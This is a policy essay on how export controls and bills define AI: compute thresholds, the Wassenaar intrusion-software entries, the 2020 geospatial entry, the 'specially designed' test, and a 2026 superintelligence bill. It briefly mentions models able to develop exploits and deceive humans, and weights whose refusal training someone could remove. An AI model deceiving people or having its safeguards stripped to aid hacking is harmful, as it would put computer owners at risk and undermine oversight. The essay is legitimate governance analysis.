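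Ho and colleagues' newer estimate is about sixfold a year, but the uncertainty ranges from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because k is hard to estimate. Their calculation gave fourfold and fivefold for two generations of Llama and twentyfold for the third, a result they distrusted. They excluded distilled models, although a government worried about who can catch up would want them included.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay that does include such models, tracked which model reached each level of an index of test scores with the least training compute, then averaged the trends using subjective weights. One commenter on the essay thought sixtyfold was an overestimate but threefold was too low.

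The table shows what each rate does to an ability that first took 10^26 operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months |

Even the slowest of these rates erases a tenfold margin in about two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at a threefold yearly rate, a training run that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

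Past rates of algorithmic progress may not continue. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text. Both changes pay off more at larger scale, and developers were scaling up at the same time. If so, much of the apparent yearly progress depended on increases in training compute, and a developer that stays at 10^25 operations will not automatically improve at the same pace.

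Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. A government that wants its limit to cover only the most advanced models must therefore raise it fivefold each year, while one that wants to keep covering a particular dangerous ability must lower it, sixfold a year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. A limit of 10^26 set at the start of 2025 would have to reach 2.5×10^27 by the start of 2027 under the first policy and fall to 2.8×10^24 under the second, a difference of about nine hundred times. BIS wanted both, since it targeted the most advanced models because it thought controlling others was futile, but justified the control by what a model could help someone do.

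The two bounds in the Stanford study converged in the same way, but computer makers took years to close the gap. With AI models, developers can reach the ability that justified a limit of 10^26 operations with less training compute within months.

A fixed limit also covers more models over time. According to Longterm Wiki, by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 operations, the threshold for the European presumption, but China's DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3×10^24 operations, was below that threshold.

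### Ability that the count misses

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model under a training-compute limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an already trained model, or spend more compute when the model is in use. The first three use less new training compute because they start from someone else's work. A legal definition can also count the compute used for that earlier work, as BIS tried to do for text generated by other models, but only if the exporter knows how much was used.

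Since late 2024 the most capable models have been "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress rose from 0.35 points a year before April 2024 to 0.69 after. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, the additional training for reasoning, which follows the main training run, can improve a model's performance a good deal with very little compute. It can therefore add little to a model's compute count, even if the count includes fine-tuning, as BIS's did.

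*Beyond Training* found that none of the regimes it surveyed covers the compute used to run a model. A model's owner can make the same weights more capable by having the model write out long chains of reasoning, or by generating a hundred answers and keeping the best one. An export entry cannot easily account for this, because the buyer has not decided at the time of sale how much compute to use. The seller could at most estimate how the model performs with a stated amount of compute. Hardware controls do affect this use, unlike limits on training compute, because buyers need chips for it.

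### A filter or a licence requirement

The main arguments about compute limits date from 2024, when the European limit was new. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They thought a model above the limit should get a closer look, for example through capability tests, but that compute alone should not determine what a developer must do.

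In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, described the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She considered fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (both quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Compute correlates with capability among models of the same generation trained with the same methods, which is enough for a filter in the year it is set. Hooker was right about the pace of change, and most estimates published since her paper show faster change than those she could cite. Supporters can answer that a government may update the limit. The computer controls of the 1990s are a poor precedent for such updates, since officials usually raised the limit only after industry pressed them. An AI limit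 would need revision more often, and officials would first have to decide whether to raise it or lower it.

Using compute as a filter is easier to defend in the European law than in export control. A developer wrongly caught by the EU's filter has to do some paperwork and testing, and can contest the result. An exporter of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have faced a presumption of denial for most of the world, with no test of what the model could do. The outcome would have depended almost entirely on the compute threshold, which is the use Heim and Koessler warned against.

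### The limits applied to three models

Model A, trained with 3×10^26 operations, is over every limit. Its developer would know this before training began, and the result seems reasonable because A can find flaws in software. But a model trained with the same amount of compute would also be over the limits even if it lacked that skill. The limits also would not restrict A's customers, who use it only over the internet.

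Training model B took 10^25 operations, which is exactly the European limit. The presumption applies only above that number, so a little more fine-tuning would trigger it. B nearly matches A a year later with a thirtieth of the compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold fall over that time, so A's answers would have to account for the remaining factor of five. Regulators who wanted a limit to cover B because of its capabilities would have to set it below 10^25, where it would also cover many models that nobody worries about.

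Model C, the protein designer, was trained with 10^24 operations, well below the thresholds in entry 4E091 and the European presumption. If its maker were Chinese, an American investor would have to notify the Treasury but could go ahead, because the ban on biological models applies only above 10^24 operations. The reporting threshold of 10^23 in the revoked executive order would have covered C. It would also have covered a model trained with the same amount of compute to design enzymes for washing powder, since both learn from the same kind of data.

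## Descriptions of what software does, and how they catch too much

A drafter who wants to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one trained with the same compute can describe the dangerous ability instead of setting a compute threshold. A functional definition describes what an item does or can do, whatever its technical make-up. Entry 2B232, which covers guns that can accelerate a projectile to 1.5 km/s, is close to a pure example because the number in it measures what the gun can do.

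In principle, this kind of definition suits AI well. Suppose an entry covered any model that can break into a computer without human help. A developer could not escape it by distilling a stronger model, finding better algorithms or using more compute when the model runs, all of which get around a limit on training compute. A model would be covered as soon as it acquired the ability. Officials would not have to revise the entry every year, since a break-in does the same harm whether the model behind it took 10^24 operations to train or 10^26. The control could still become pointless if models with the ability were available everywhere, but the entry would still describe the ability that causes the harm.

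The drawback is that exporters can no longer look up the answer on a data sheet. They have to decide whether their product "breaks into" computers, which security companies do every day at the owners' request. Governments ran into this problem when they tried to control spyware.

### What Wassenaar members controlled in 2013

In 2012 researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, traced spyware aimed at Bahraini activists to Gamma, a European company that sold to governments. They also linked an attack on Moroccan journalists to Hacking Team, an Italian firm. In December 2013 Wassenaar members added two kinds of surveillance technology to their lists, which the Export Compliance Training Institute traces to proposals by France and the United Kingdom. One of the additions covered systems for monitoring internet traffic. The other concerned "intrusion software", which had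 a two-part definition:

1. Its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off area where a device runs code it does not trust).
2. It extracts or alters data on the device, or it changes the normal course of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

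Notes to the definition excluded several kinds of product, including debuggers (tools for stepping through a running program) and software that owners install to track lost equipment.

The members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled the tools and knowledge around it, in three entries.

| Entry | Wording of 2013 | Wording after the changes of 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5, systems and equipment | Specially designed for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | Specially designed for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering it |
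| 4.D.4, software | The same | The same new verbs; a note excludes software that only provides basic updates |
| 4.E.1.c, technology | Know-how for developing intrusion software | The same; a note excludes reporting flaws and responding to attacks |

When a police force buys a spyware system, an officer uses a console to build an infected file, send it to a suspect's phone and read the suspect's messages. The file is intrusion software, but only the console needs a licence to be sent abroad. This indirect approach was apparently meant to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious software. It also means that victims don't export a controlled item when they travel abroad with an infected laptop.

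Experts involved in the negotiations told the legal forum Just Security that they meant to curb trade in the systems that spread and run intrusion software, including large commercial surveillance programs. They did not mean to control the exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that security researchers use legitimately. Many readers missed the distinction. The digital rights group Access Now called the controls "controversial and poorly understood", partly because the definition was separate from the entries that relied on it.

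But the know-how entry was not limited in the same way. It applied whether or not a console or a police customer was involved. Anyone who explained to a foreigner how to get past a sandbox was arguably supplying technology for developing intrusion software, even though the finished exploit could be exported freely.

### The American proposal of 2015

The EU applied the new entries from the end of 2014. BIS published its version for comment in the Federal Register in May 2015, as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, the proposed rule would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, left few licence exceptions and required applicants to supply more information. BIS said that the entries would cover penetration-testing products, which companies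 use to find weak spots by attacking their own networks, and that the know-how entry would cover proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Officials would presume denial of licences for products that supported "zero-day" exploits, meaning attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

BIS received 264 comments. The 2019 article *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* describes a vocal protast across the international technology industry. The objections concerned everyday work. A researcher in Texas who finds a security flaw in a German company's router will normally send the company a working demonstration, because engineers often dismiss a report without one. Under the proposal, the researcher might first need a licence. An American company might also need one if its security team included engineers in Zurich or foreign engineers in California, because showing them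 controlled know-how is also an export. Google predicted that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

The 2013 entries caused some damage before the American rule existed. Japan had already put them into its own law when, in September 2015, HP withdrew from sponsoring a Tokyo contest that awards researchers prizes for breaking into phones. HP cited the legal difficulty of moving the winning exploits out of Japan.

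Google's figure was a forecast by a company that wanted the proposal dropped, and the published-information exclusion would have reduced the burden. *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), a Dutch blog post, pointed out that the controls did not apply to technology available to the general public or to basic scientific research. But this exclusion is least useful in the most important period, between finding a flaw and repairing it, when responsible researchers keep the details private because publishing them would help attackers. The proposal would have pushed researchers towards publishing early or not reporting flaws abroad at all.

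The computer scientist Sergey Bratus thought the problem went deeper than careless drafting. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), he argued that the definition was an attempt to describe a class of technical capabilities independently of anyone's intent. He saw the appeal of this approach, which avoids the difficulty of judging intent and is established practice in export control, but he thought it failed for software and called the Wassenaar wording "pseudo-technical".

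A criminal hacker and a penetration tester both want a program that evades a company's antivirus software and gives them access to its network. Only the tester has a contract with the company. Because the program is the same, no description of it, however exact, can cover the criminal's copy and exclude the tester's. The drafters of the gear-grinder entry did not have this problem, because almost no harmless customer needs gears of the size and accuracy it specifies.

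The wording did cover the kind of product it was written for. Hacking Team needed a licence from the Italian government, and in 2015 it got one that was valid for dozens of countries. Italy withdrew the licence in March 2016, after hackers had published the company's internal files and the press had reported on its customers. Officials could have stopped a seller that the entries targeted but at first chose not to, and a better definition would not have changed that.

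### Two kinds of repair

BIS did not go ahead with its proposal. In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, then Commerce Secretary, told industry groups that the United States would ask the other Wassenaar members to remove the know-how entry. They kept it, but over two years of negotiation they agreed to narrower wording.

Part of that change was to the description, where "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with". The new text already appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides on its list changes from 2012 to 2016. Defenders often run captured malicious software in a sealed test machine to see what it does. Under a literal reading of the old text, a machine built for that purpose is designed for the operation of intrusion software, but it does not command or deliver any. Members did not change the definition of intrusion software, which was the part that Bratus had attacked.

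The notes that members added to the know-how entry in December 2017 instead exempt information based on who receives it and why. They cover "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", which roughly mean sharing information with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The same working demonstration is free of control when sent to the router company's engineers, but may need a licence when sent to a broker who buys exploits for resale.

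The United States adopted the entries only in October 2021. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2021) that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or attacks that disrupt networks, and its press release, *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), presented the rule as protecting private citizens. BIS later postponed the rule's effective date from January to March 2022. This time BIS added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which permits exports to most destinations without an application. It does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran, most sales to governments in a longer list of countries of concern, or many private customers in China and Russia. It also excludes any sale in which the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's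 permission.

The owner's permission distinguishes a tester from an intruder. Drafters could not write that condition into the description of the product, so BIS put it in the exemption, where it applies to what the customer plans to do. An exporter has to find out about the customer to apply it.

Sorting the ordinary work that the 2015 proposal threatened by what eventually released it gives a fairly clear result.

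| Ordinary work | What released it |
|---|---|
| Running captured malicious software on a test machine | New verbs in the entries |
| Sending a flaw and a working demonstration to the software's maker | The note on vulnerability disclosure |
| Explaining exploit techniques to a foreign colleague in the United States | Exception ACE, for most nationalities |
| Selling a penetration-testing product to a bank in Brazil | Exception ACE |

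Only the test machine was released by a better description of the product. The other activities still fit the description, and exemptions let them through. An exemption helps an exporter less than an entry that never covered the product, because the exporter must confirm for each export that the conditions still hold as customers and countries change. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) judged ACE so dependent on the facts of each sale that it would help only with a narrow subset of exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* (2021) warned of considerable new complexity for people in cybersecurity. Both firms sell help with complex rules, but the text of the exception supports them. To use it, a small company selling a testing tool has to work out whether its customer counts as a government body, which country groups the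 customer's country belongs to and what the customer intends to do.

*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, written after the 2017 changes, still found many difficult problems in controlling offensive security tools through multilateral lists.

### From whole branches of AI to one kind of program

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, after the negotiators had narrowed a definition that covered too much. The act requires the government to identify, for control, "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on fourteen broad categories. Under artificial intelligence it listed neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech recognition, natural language processing and planning, among other fields. Its examples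 included game playing and machine translation.

These were headings for a consultation, and BIS never proposed them as an entry, but they show what a functional definition looks like before anyone has narrowed it. "Software that recognises speech" describes what a product does, so it covers software used in a telephone banking line, a hearing aid or a military listening post. Speech recognition was also on sale in almost every country, so a licence requirement would have burdened American sellers without depriving foreign buyers of much.

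The first AI software entry that followed was close to the opposite extreme. In January 2020 BIS required a licence, for every destination except Canada, to export certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, mainly pictures taken from satellites and aircraft. The software had to be "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, then the usual design for recognising images, to analyse such imagery and point clouds (sets of measured positions that together form a three-dimensional surface). It also had to meet all four of these conditions:

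1. It gives the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples.
2. It evens out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the positive examples.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from these examples.
4. It then uses the trained network to find the object in other imagery, by matching rotational patterns.

Probably few companies sold a product that met every condition. The popular general toolkits for training neural networks did not, because nobody had designed them specially for satellite pictures. A network already trained to spot tanks fell outside the entry too, since it covered the software that does the training. A seller could avoid the entry by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands. It could also leave out the step that evens out rotation and instead show the network many rotated copies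 of each example, which was already a common technique. Either way, the resulting program would find tanks about as well.

BIS put the entry in a temporary series for items not yet on any multilateral list. Entries in that series lapse after a year unless BIS extends them, and extensions are meant to give the government time to persuade its partners to adopt the same control. BIS extended this one in January 2021, but the Wassenaar members do not appear to have adopted a matching entry.

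The geospatial entry does well on the standards for a good definition that the intrusion entries did badly on. An exporter could check its conditions in an afternoon, and hardly any harmless product met them all. But developers could easily have designed around it, and it depended on a type of neural network that they have since partly replaced with others. BIS made the entry narrow by describing how the program worked, that is, its make-up. Only the opening words, about analysing imagery, described its function.

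### The superintelligence bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a domestic bill that defines AI by function and includes prison terms. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but any government that wanted to control AI by what it can do would need similar definitions. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists export controls among the policies for preventing superintelligence abroad.

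According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill describes superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary had a looser version of the first test, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The choice between matching and beating people could determine whether a whole generation of models is covered. As reported, neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field.

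The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the term means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The six include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

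Reason mainly objects that these traits describe AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' own press release, in which they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

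The article also objects that the bill bases punishment on what systems could do, not on harm they have done. This objection is weaker, since every control based on ability does the same. The gun entry rightly applies before anyone fires the gun. The phrase "could lead to" is harder to defend because it defines a trait by its possible contribution to a system nobody has built, so a developer has no way to test for it. The six listed traits give some guidance, but the penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer who released a model without checking for the traits could be at risk even if it never meant to build them in.

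The sponsors' closest answer to the article predates it. When they presented the bill, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. Reason reports that in November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI). When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions the term only once and does not define it.

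If the sponsors want to reach today's strongest models and have described them correctly, the definition is not overbroad for those models, but it also covers any other system that has one of the traits. Almost any language model that can write a con artist's dialogue has some capacity to deceive humans. The general models that a hospital might use to look for new drugs are also good at writing the code that companies use to train AI. Casar cannot easily keep the medical breakthroughs and ban every system with a precursor trait if the same systems offer the breakthroughs and have such a trait.

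The bill also uses a numerical threshold. According to Stan, its temporary pause on advanced AI applies to systems trained on 10^25 operations or more. The pause ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set its rules. The sponsors therefore chose the more certain kind of definition for the pause and the vaguer kind for the permanent ban. The reverse would be better for developers, who have more to lose from misreading the ban.

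### The wordings applied to three models

| Wording | Model A (general, finds software flaws, online only) | Model B (general, open-weight) | Model C (designs proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion entries after 2017 | The model is probably outside, because its maker did not design it for attacks; some of its answers may be controlled know-how | Outside, probably for the same reason and in any case because its weights are public | Outside |
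| Geospatial entry of 2020 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| AI headings of 2018, if BIS had made them an entry | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Precursor traits in the 2026 bill | Probably covered, for hacking and perhaps for automating AI research | Probably covered, for the same traits | Perhaps covered, for help with biological weapons |
| Pause at 10^25 operations in the same bill | Covered | Covered, exactly at the limit | Outside |

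Model A's answers are hard to classify under the intrusion entries. Suppose a customer in another country asks A how to defeat a particular phone's sandbox, and A explains. The explanation looks like technology for developing intrusion software. If the customer plans to report the flaw to the phone's maker, the note on vulnerability disclosure may release the explanation from control. But A's developer, which handles millions of requests a day without reading them, does not know what the customer will do, and it may not count as the exporter.

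A might well identify vehicles in satellite photographs better than the programs controlled in 2020, but the geospatial entry would not cover it because it was not specially designed to train a convolutional network.

### Verb, qualifier or generality

Some of these definitions catch too much because of the verb they use. The Wassenaar members fixed one such fault by replacing "operation" and "communication with," which covered defenders' equipment, with "command and control," which mostly does not. Lawmakers can make this kind of repair easily once they know which innocent products the verb covers. "Automate" and "deceive" are also matters of degree. A program that tidies up a researcher's code automates a little AI research, so a drafter who wants to exclude it has to say how much automation is too much.

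A description of what software does is harder to narrow when the fact that matters is outside the product, such as whether the owner of the targeted system has given permission. Adding "without authorisation" to the description of a hacking tool doesn't help an exporter who inspects the tool, because it runs the same way with or without permission. BIS could use the phrase only as a condition on the sale.

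Generality is a separate problem, and better wording of the function does little to solve it. Suppose an entry covers every product that can perform a named function. If most products have a single function, the entry covers the products made for that job. But a general-purpose model has thousands of functions, so it falls under many such entries at once. Drafters usually respond to overbreadth by adding conditions. For example, an entry might cover only software that can find a flaw, write an exploit for it and hide the result from antivirus programs. This narrows the entry when products are specialised, since few can do all three. But a good general model can do all three, so the added conditions remove the specialised tools from the entry and leave the general model in. Listing the traits as alternatives, as the superintelligence bill does, covers both the specialised tools and the general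 model.

Conditions on how the product works exclude general models, which kept the geospatial entry so narrow. But they also bring back the weakness a functional definition was supposed to fix, because a developer can change the method and keep the ability.

A drafter could instead control only products that reach a set level of skill, which requires testing, or only products built for a particular purpose. The intrusion entries already take the second approach. They exclude Model A only because nobody "specially designed" it to produce intrusion software, even though it may do so better than some of the products they cover.

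## Definitions by what a product was designed for

"Specially designed", the phrase that probably keeps Model A out of the intrusion entries, is the main design-purpose test in American export law. Unlike a functional definition, such a test controls a product according to what its maker designed it for, so the law can treat two identical machines differently if their makers had different purposes in mind. An engineer can find out what a machine does by running it, but finding out what its maker intended usually requires reading contracts, drawings and letters from the time of its development.

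Drafters have often used the phrase "specially designed" when they could not describe a product more precisely. At a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the Western group that coordinated export controls during the Cold War, American delegates said that members had resorted to it in several cases where the equipment they wanted to embargo was hard to define exactly. The minutes of that meeting later became evidence in a criminal case about what the phrase meant.

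### The control panel case

A hot isostatic press applies equal pressure to a material from every side, and can make carbon composites dense enough for missile parts. In 1988 the United States restricted exports of presses with a chamber at least 5 inches across, along with "specially designed" controls for them. The First Circuit's appeals ruling in *United States v. Lachman* (2004) describes a case involving one such control, taking disputed evidence in the government's favour.

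In 1985 the American company Fiber Materials and its partners agreed to sell India's government an 18-inch press and a control panel. In January 1987 the parties changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no licence. On the same day the company's president wrote in a signed letter that the panel would have extra capacity for a larger vessel later. The panel could run five heating zones, but the small press had only two, and a switch turned off the other three. The sellers shipped the press and panel without a licence in 1988. Three years later their engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

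Prosecutors argued that "specially designed" covered any panel designed to be able to run a controlled press, even if it could also run an uncontrolled one. The defendants said it covered only panels designed exclusively for controlled presses. The trial judge told the jury that running a controlled press could be one purpose among several, and the jury convicted. The defendants then produced the 1975 minutes, in which the American delegates had used the phrase in the exclusive sense. In 2003 the judge acquitted them because he found the phrase too vague for a criminal prosecution, though he had "no doubt" that they had tried to exploit the imprecision. In 2004, sixteen years after the shipment, the appeals court overturned the acquittal.

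The phrase appeared more than a hundred times in the 1988 list, so the uncertainty affected far more than presses. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) describes companies in the same industry interpreting the phrase in incompatible ways. Some treated a part as controlled after any slight modification for a controlled product. Others applied the exclusive meaning, which BIS used only for missile-related items, to everything they sold. Even so, some companies told BIS that the phrase had a natural and easily understood meaning.

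### The definition of 2013

BIS wrote the new definition in two parts, because it found it easier to say what the phrase should leave out than what it should include. The first part covers an item in either of two cases:

- As a result of its development, the item has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance, characteristics or functions in the entry.
- The item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed product.

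The second of these would by itself cover every screw in a fighter aircraft, so the other part of the definition releases items on six grounds. Here "lightly controlled" means controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons.

| Ground | What it releases |
|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Items that officials have already ruled not to be specially designed |
| (b)(2) | Simple hardware such as screws, washers, springs and wire |
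| (b)(3) | Items equivalent to one used in an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product that is, or has been, in production |
| (b)(4) | Items whose developer knew they would go into controlled products and also into uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones |
| (b)(5) | General-purpose items, developed with no particular product or type of product in mind |
| (b)(6) | Items developed only for uncontrolled products, or for these and lightly controlled ones |

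The last three grounds depend on what the developer knew. An exporter who relies on them needs documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. The six grounds apply to parts and software but not to complete machines, for which "peculiarly responsible" is the only test.

That first test does not refer to the maker's intentions. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates it with an entry on equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal, and someone could wire one to a charge, but the entry does not cover it. The Bureau's explanation is that the opener has a short range and simple coding, and it does not cite the opener's intended use. The American definition of "specially designed" is therefore partly functional, and purpose matters mainly in the releases.

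BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft. If the maker reshapes the pump only to fit a military aircraft, (b)(3) releases it. If the maker also uses stronger materials to raise its pumping pressure, (b)(3) no longer applies.

The definition would at first cover Fiber Materials' panel, as an accessory for use with a large press. But (b)(4) releases an item that its developer knowingly made for both controlled and uncontrolled products, and the president's letter of 1987 documents both uses. That letter, which helped the prosecution, would now help the defence unless officials concluded from the whole file that the small press was a pretext. An identical panel planned for large presses alone would need a licence.

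Suppose a company writes a program in which radiologists mark tumours on scans and then train a neural network to find them. The program has all four features in the 2020 geospatial software entry, and an army could use it to find vehicles in satellite pictures. The company can argue that its program, like the garage door opener, has nothing peculiarly suited to satellite imagery. If officials disagreed, the company could use its plans to show under (b)(6) that it wrote the program only for uncontrolled medical equipment. If it later adapted the program to read map coordinates, it would probably lose both defences for that version, because a change in basic capability counts as new development.

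The law firm Orrick's *U.S. Government Begins Implementing Export Control Reforms* (2013) called the definition "elaborate and unnatural". It is elaborate, but it settled the question at issue in the Lachman case, and a company with good records can usually tell whether its product meets the definition.

### A product's main job

The encryption category uses a different purpose test. Ordinary products from cars to exercise bikes now encrypt some of their messages, so a control on everything that uses encryption would cover them too. Wassenaar members agreed on a note in December 2009 to exclude products whose main job lies elsewhere, and the United States adopted it in the Federal Register in 2010. BIS later moved the test into entry 5A002 and restated it positively. The entry now covers a product only if its primary function is information security or computing, or if it is a communications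 or networking system. (It also covers some products that contain a separately controlled encryption component.)

BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5* defines an item's primary function as its obvious or main purpose, the one that does not exist to support another function. The control does not cover a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of drinks, because the message only helps it sell drinks. It covers a chat app, whose main purpose is communication, but not an app through which a garage tells customers about their car repairs, even though that app also sends messages and might encrypt them in the same way.

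Exporters can usually apply this test by looking at the product, without searching for old documents. It treats generality in the opposite way from (b)(5) of the 2013 definition, under which general purpose is a reason to release a part. An ordinary laptop is inside the entry because general computing is its primary function, but a child's laptop that connects only to a reading course is outside. Both choices make sense for hardware, because a general-purpose connector reveals little about the missile it might end up in, while a general-purpose computer can encrypt anything its owner likes.

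### Why the tests fail for general-purpose models

The case against using such tests for AI has three steps:

1. The developer of a general-purpose model does not design it for any single function.
2. The abilities that governments want to control can arise as by-products of general training.
3. A purpose test therefore cannot separate a general model that has a dangerous ability from one that lacks it. Depending on how the law treats generality, the test releases both or covers both.

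The first step is true, but a model with no single purpose may still have several specific ones. For example, developers train models to write code because programmers pay for them. Under the interpretation given to the Lachman jury, one controlled purpose among many would be enough to meet the definition. Under (b)(4), having both controlled and uncontrolled purposes would be a reason to release the model from control.

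Evidence for the second step comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train it for its hacking skills, which came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called its ability to develop exploits a step-change and a primary reason for the restricted release. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found an advance over earlier models.

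The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes the origin of these skills, suggesting that the jump probably came largely from explicit reinforcement learning (training by reward on chosen tasks). This is an outsider's guess that only Anthropic's training records could settle. Under a purpose test, every developer would have a reason to describe such skills as accidental.

Even if the first such model's skills were a by-product, that is harder to argue for its successors, because Anthropic knew what this kind of training could produce by the time it launched Claude Mythos 5 in June. The American releases depend on what a developer knows, whether or not it wants the result. But they concern knowledge of the products an item will go into, and it is unclear how that would apply to a skill.

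The third step describes what the two American tests already do. Applied to models, the general-purpose release would exempt both a model that can carry out a complete attack and one that can barely program, while the encryption entry's treatment of laptops would cover both. BIS acknowledged the limits of defining items by purpose in 2013, when it wrote that if an item is significant enough to control regardless of what its designer intended, the government has to list it expressly.

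### Finding purpose in the record

Defenders of purpose tests can reply that a model's development, like a control panel's, leaves plenty of evidence, most directly in its training data. If a developer rewarded a model thousands of times for breaking into test networks, its hacking ability is hard to call an accident. But a developer might use the same exercises to help companies find their own weak spots, and a model can learn much of the skill from ordinary code and bug reports. A purpose test would then treat two equally capable models differently because only one was deliberately trained to hack.

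Fine-tuning shows more clearly what a model is designed for, since the company doing it has chosen a task for it. Under the 2013 rules, the fine-tuned model would probably count as a new development with its own purpose. This helps only if the company fine-tunes the model before export. A customer abroad who already has the weights can fine-tune them later, and BIS fixes an item's status at the development stage, regardless of what anyone does with it afterwards.

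Safeguards are weaker evidence of what a model was designed for. A developer that trains a model to refuse hacking requests can say it never meant the model for attacks, but the refusals also show that the developer knew the model had the ability. The garage door opener's short range limits what the opener can do, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the ability, and someone with the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

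Marketing plans already count as evidence under the American rules, and they are useful against sellers who advertise spyware to police forces. They are less useful against the developer of a general-purpose model, who would truthfully advertise that it finds and repairs flaws, which is much the same skill that spyware depends on. Companies can also write documents with the law in mind. In the Lachman case, the revised order indicated a small press, while a letter signed the same day indicated a large one.

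The reply is much stronger for specialised products. Suppose a firm builds a program around Model A that lets an operator choose a target, directs A's attack and collects the stolen files. The intrusion entries would cover this program, whatever the status of A, because it is specially designed to command intrusion software. That result is sensible for a seller of finished spyware, but it does less to stop a skilled buyer, who could write a similar program or have a good coding model write most of it.

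### Models A, B and C

Model A's status depends partly on whether the law treats its weights as software. If it does, A might have properties "peculiarly responsible" for producing intrusion software, since it can do what weaker models cannot. Its developer would answer that these properties are ordinary programming skills, or would rely on (b)(5) and its design documents. BIS wanted a definition that ten people given the same facts would apply in the same way, but ten people might well disagree about Model A.

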